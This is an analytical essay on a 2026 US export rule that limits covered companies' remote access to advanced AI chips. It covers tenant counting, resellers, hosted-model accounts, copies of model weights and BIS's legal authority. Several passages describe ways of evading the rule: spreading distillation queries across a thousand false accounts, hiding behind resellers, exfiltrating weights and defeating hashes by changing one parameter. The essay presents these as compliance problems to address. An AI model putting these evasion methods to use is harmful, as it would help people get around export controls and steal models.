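A license is needed only if the seller has "knowledge", but under American export rules that includes being aware that something is highly probable. A seller also can't protect itself by not asking. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if the data center can't or won't supply enough information, the seller is presumed to have knowledge until it resolves the doubt.

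Suppose a data center in Poland orders 500 B200s. It names 40 tenants and their owners to the seller, but one tenant is a reseller that won't identify its customers. If that reseller has access to only 300 H100s, or 4.7 million TPP, and no other tenant is covered, the seller can probably resolve the doubt without the names, because the unnamed customers couldn't exceed the limit. If the reseller has a claim on 1,000 H100s, the seller needs the names, a license or a different buyer.

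The presumption improves on the incentives in other certificate schemes because silence counts against the seller, whereas a biodiesel buyer that didn't ask questions could hope to avoid trouble. But it does much less about false information than about missing information. The Super Micro case allegedly involved false leases, and a false list of tenants would be no harder to make. Errors also build up along the chain. If the reseller, the data center and the seller each pass on a tenant's true owner 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, the right name reaches BIS only 73 percent of the time.

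The seller's checks also take place before the sale, and tenants can change afterwards, so the rule treats a change of use as a transfer. If a data center with only European tenants later gives a covered company more than 12 million TPP, the owner or operator then needs a license, even if no chips have moved. A seller who ships without a license has to warn the buyer about this duty, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). WilmerHale writes that an operator is liable even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centers that already served covered companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

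### Two thousand chips and a part-time tenant

The limit is simple to apply when a tenant has its own locked room of chips, but harder when tenants share a cluster. Suppose a data center has 2,000 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 31.7 million, and a covered tenant uses 30 percent of the chip-hours. The tenant might use all 2,000 chips for 7.2 hours every night, or 600 chips around the clock, with the operator's software assigning whichever 600 are free.

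| What is counted | All 2,000 chips, 7.2 hours a day | Any 600 chips, all day |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip within the tenant's reach | 31.7 million TPP | 31.7 million TPP |
| The most chips in use at once | 31.7 million | 9.5 million |
| The average over time | 9.5 million | 9.5 million |

The tenant does the same amount of work in both columns, but it is far over the limit by one measure and safely under it by the other.

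The wording suggests that the limit applies to capacity rather than an average over time. TPP measures speed, and BIS adds it up across the chips in a group. The test is whether the data center "is providing or will provide access to" more than 12 million TPP, and a company with the whole cluster to itself every night has access to 31.7 million TPP during those hours. An average would also need an averaging period, and the limit as the law firms quote it has none. Legal 500 also interprets the limit as TPP "made available" to covered companies.

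The choice between the first and second rows is less clear. Katten advises operators to track the computing power "allocated" to each group of customers, which would suit a tenant with a fixed cap of 600 chips. "Access" could also include every chip the software might assign. None of the law firms describes a rule for shared chips. Morrison Foerster lists the aggregation method among the main issues companies should raise in comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027. Until BIS answers, a cautious operator would put covered tenants on a separate group of fewer than 758 H100s, where all the measures stay below the limit.

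Averaging chip use over a year limits a tenant's total computation to what 757 chips could do running steadily, but the tenant could use it all in one burst. With 100,000 H100s, it could use a year's allowance in under three days and finish before anyone checked a monthly log. Counting capacity prevents such bursts, but it is a poor guide to how much training took place because it treats a company that borrows 2,000 chips for one afternoon the same as one that occupies them all year.

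The older control may need a different measure. A part-time tenant that can reach all 2,000 chips has access to 100 percent of the capacity, but it would not be considered the "primary" user if others used 70 percent of the hours. An operator could then be over one limit, measured by capacity, and under the other, measured by use, so it would have to record both figures.

Operators also need to know whether the limit applies to covered tenants together or separately. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data center, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that covered "companies" receive, and the plural suggests a combined total. Katten's advice to track each customer group separately would leave both tenants under the limit. Using the combined total is safer for an operator but harder, because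 the operator has to identify every covered tenant, however small, before adding up their TPP.

### When the tenant is a reseller

Resellers can make a covered company's share look smaller than it is. Suppose a covered company rents 400 of the 2,000 H100s directly from the data center. A reseller in Singapore rents another 1,000 and lets the same company use 500 of them. The data center's records show a covered tenant with 6.3 million TPP and a Singaporean tenant that isn't covered. The reseller's records show a customer with 7.9 million TPP. Both records are accurate and neither exceeds the limit, but the company has 900 chips and 14.2 million TPP in total. The rule also applies to indirect access, so the data center has to get the reseller's customer list to find out that the data center needs a license.

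Once both firms report, double counting becomes likely. The data center lists the 400 chips it rents out directly, plus the other 500 because it has learned about the reseller's customer. The reseller also reports the 500. Adding up the reports gives 1,400 chips and 22.2 million TPP, because the same 500 chips appear under two customers.

A covered total should therefore start from the chips:

*A* = sum of the TPP of every chip that at least one covered company can use

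The sum counts each chip once, no matter how many tenants can use it or how many firms report it. This gives the correct total of 900 chips for the company. If two covered companies take turns on the same 500 chips, one by day and the other at night, the sum is 7.9 million TPP. Adding up each company's access would give 15.8 million TPP and falsely indicate a violation.

Each report has to identify the chips, or at least the servers, along with the times of use and the party at the end of the chain. A cloud company's scheduling software records which chips each job used. The company usually doesn't know who is using a reseller's account, and the reseller doesn't know the chips' serial numbers, so someone has to combine their records.

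Contracts can partly fill this gap in the record. Katten recommends clauses that forbid resale to covered companies and let the data center audit the reseller and cut off its access. The audit right is more useful than the resale ban, which alone is only another signed statement, provided that the data center sometimes uses it against a profitable customer.

### Accounts on a hosted model

A company that can't rent chips may be able to use a finished model instead. If the model runs on its developer's own servers, users send every question through an account, and the developer can log the account, the time and the number of tokens. The developer can also check a customer's identity before opening an account or unlocking a dangerous function, such as help with finding software flaws. The log covers all use of the service, but it doesn't reliably show who is behind each account.

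False accounts are especially useful for distilling a competitor's model from its answers. Suppose a rival wants 10 billion tokens of answers within ten days, enough for a million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each. A single account would need a billion tokens a day and would stand out at once. If the rival spread the requests over a thousand accounts under different names, each would need only a million tokens a day, which could look like normal use by a busy software team.

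Identity checks make false accounts more expensive, but not impossible. If a convincing identity costs $100, a thousand cost $100,000, much less than the $6 million usually quoted for training DeepSeek-V3. The developer will probably do better by looking for accounts controlled by the same person or group. These accounts may share payment cards or network addresses, or send similar questions at regular intervals.

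Such a search produces many false alarms, since nearly all accounts are honest. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts are false. A test that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones will flag 900 false accounts and 9,990 honest ones. Only about one flagged account in twelve is false, so the developer can't just close them all. It could slow them down, ask for more proof, or have staff read a sample of the traffic, but each of these burdens honest customers.

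Intermediaries obscure who is using a model, as they do with chips. A firm that builds a tutoring app on a model may have one account with the model's developer and 10,000 users of its own. The developer's log then shows one customer, who has passed every check, and nothing about the person who typed the question.

### Copies of the weights

Once someone else has a model's weights, they can run it without asking the developer, so a log of accounts won't record their use. Auditors can check chips by confirming that the opening stock plus receipts equals shipments plus the closing stock, but this check doesn't work for weights, because they can be copied.

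Suppose a developer has one copy of a model and a thief copies it over the network. The opening stock is 1, the developer records no receipts or shipments, and the closing stock is 1. The difference is zero, so the books balance despite the theft. If the developer instead lawfully sends a copy to a partner and records the shipment, the opening and closing stocks are still 1, but the difference is −1, which indicates a problem when nothing is wrong. Both errors occur because this accounting works only when whatever leaves a place is no longer there.

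A regulator can work out the maximum number of chips from the foundry's records. A list of authorized copies of a model gives only the minimum number of copies, because an inspector can confirm that a listed copy exists, but no inspection can rule out unlisted ones.

A developer can monitor the movement of data. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take seven and a half days, which gives someone time to notice. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut that to under two days, and a person with a portable drive wouldn't need the network.

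Hashes help to identify a copy of a model's weights that an investigator has already found. They work only on exact copies, so a thief can defeat them by altering a single parameter. A developer could also encrypt the weights and release the key only to chips whose identity it has verified. Tracking the weights would then mean tracking those chips, as long as the unencrypted weights never leave them.

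The limit on rented chips offers little protection here, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The same model needs 405 gigabytes of memory when stored at one byte per parameter, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so one server can run it. A covered company could run 94 copies on rented servers without reaching 12 million TPP.

The AI Diffusion Rule created the only US export control written for model weights, a license requirement for certain advanced models. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule removed it. This changed little in practice because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. But the current rules control models mainly through the chips that train and run them, and weights can be copied across a border without moving any chips.

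### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on everyone from chip designers to cloud companies. An operator can keep costs down by matching the check to the size of the account. A tenant restricted to one eight-chip server would need 95 accounts to exceed the limit, so a light check may be enough, with a full search of owners for anyone who wants hundreds of chips. But a covered company could open 95 small accounts under different names, a risk developers also face with distillation, so the operator would have to look for connections between accounts.

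The rule creates a hard privacy problem. A data center's list of tenants and their owners is commercially valuable, and the rule sends at least part of it to the company that sells the chips, which may do business with the tenants or their competitors. An independent auditor could keep the list and give the seller only a signed total for covered companies. It isn't clear that BIS would accept this, because it expects the seller to obtain information on the data center's checks and to be able to produce it. With models, users' questions are the sensitive material, and a developer can reduce the harm by storing identity documents separately from the conversations.

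Some customers will leave for suppliers that ask fewer questions. The rule limits where they can go because it applies according to the chips a cloud company uses, whatever the company's nationality. A Malaysian or French operator with Nvidia chips has the same duties as an American one. License applications also get a case-by-case review instead of an automatic refusal, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The customers most likely to leave are those willing to use Chinese chips. The objection is sound for them, and the United States would lose both the sale and any record of what they do.

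### Whether BIS has the authority

The most serious objection to the rule as it stands is legal. In 2009, BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. Cloud companies relied on that opinion for years.

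BIS answers that it is extending its existing controls on chips. Most of the rule fits that description, since a government that may forbid the export of a chip can also set conditions on how the buyer uses it. The argument is weaker for chips that have already been delivered. WilmerHale observes that BIS wants existing data centers to get licenses within 90 days but doesn't identify which prohibition those licenses would lift. BIS had also supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the power the bill would give it. The bill has not become law, though the House passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*).

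Government agencies seem to have disagreed about the rule. BIS (2026) described it in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split.

Congress may settle part of the question through the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Other provisions, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, would prevent Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. Eastland reported that by 4 December 2026 this bill and the Chip Security Act had each won the last approval needed to go into the annual defense bill.

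If the legislation passes, a court would have a much clearer basis for upholding limits on remote access. Its value for tracking depends on details that the negotiators had not yet published. A ban on any remote use by Chinese firms would make the calculations for the 12 million limit unnecessary, though operators would still have to find out who their tenants are. A ban that applied only above some amount of computing power would need a rule for chips that several tenants share. If the final text covers only "overseas" data centers, as Eastland's description suggests, Chinese companies could still rent chips in the United States.
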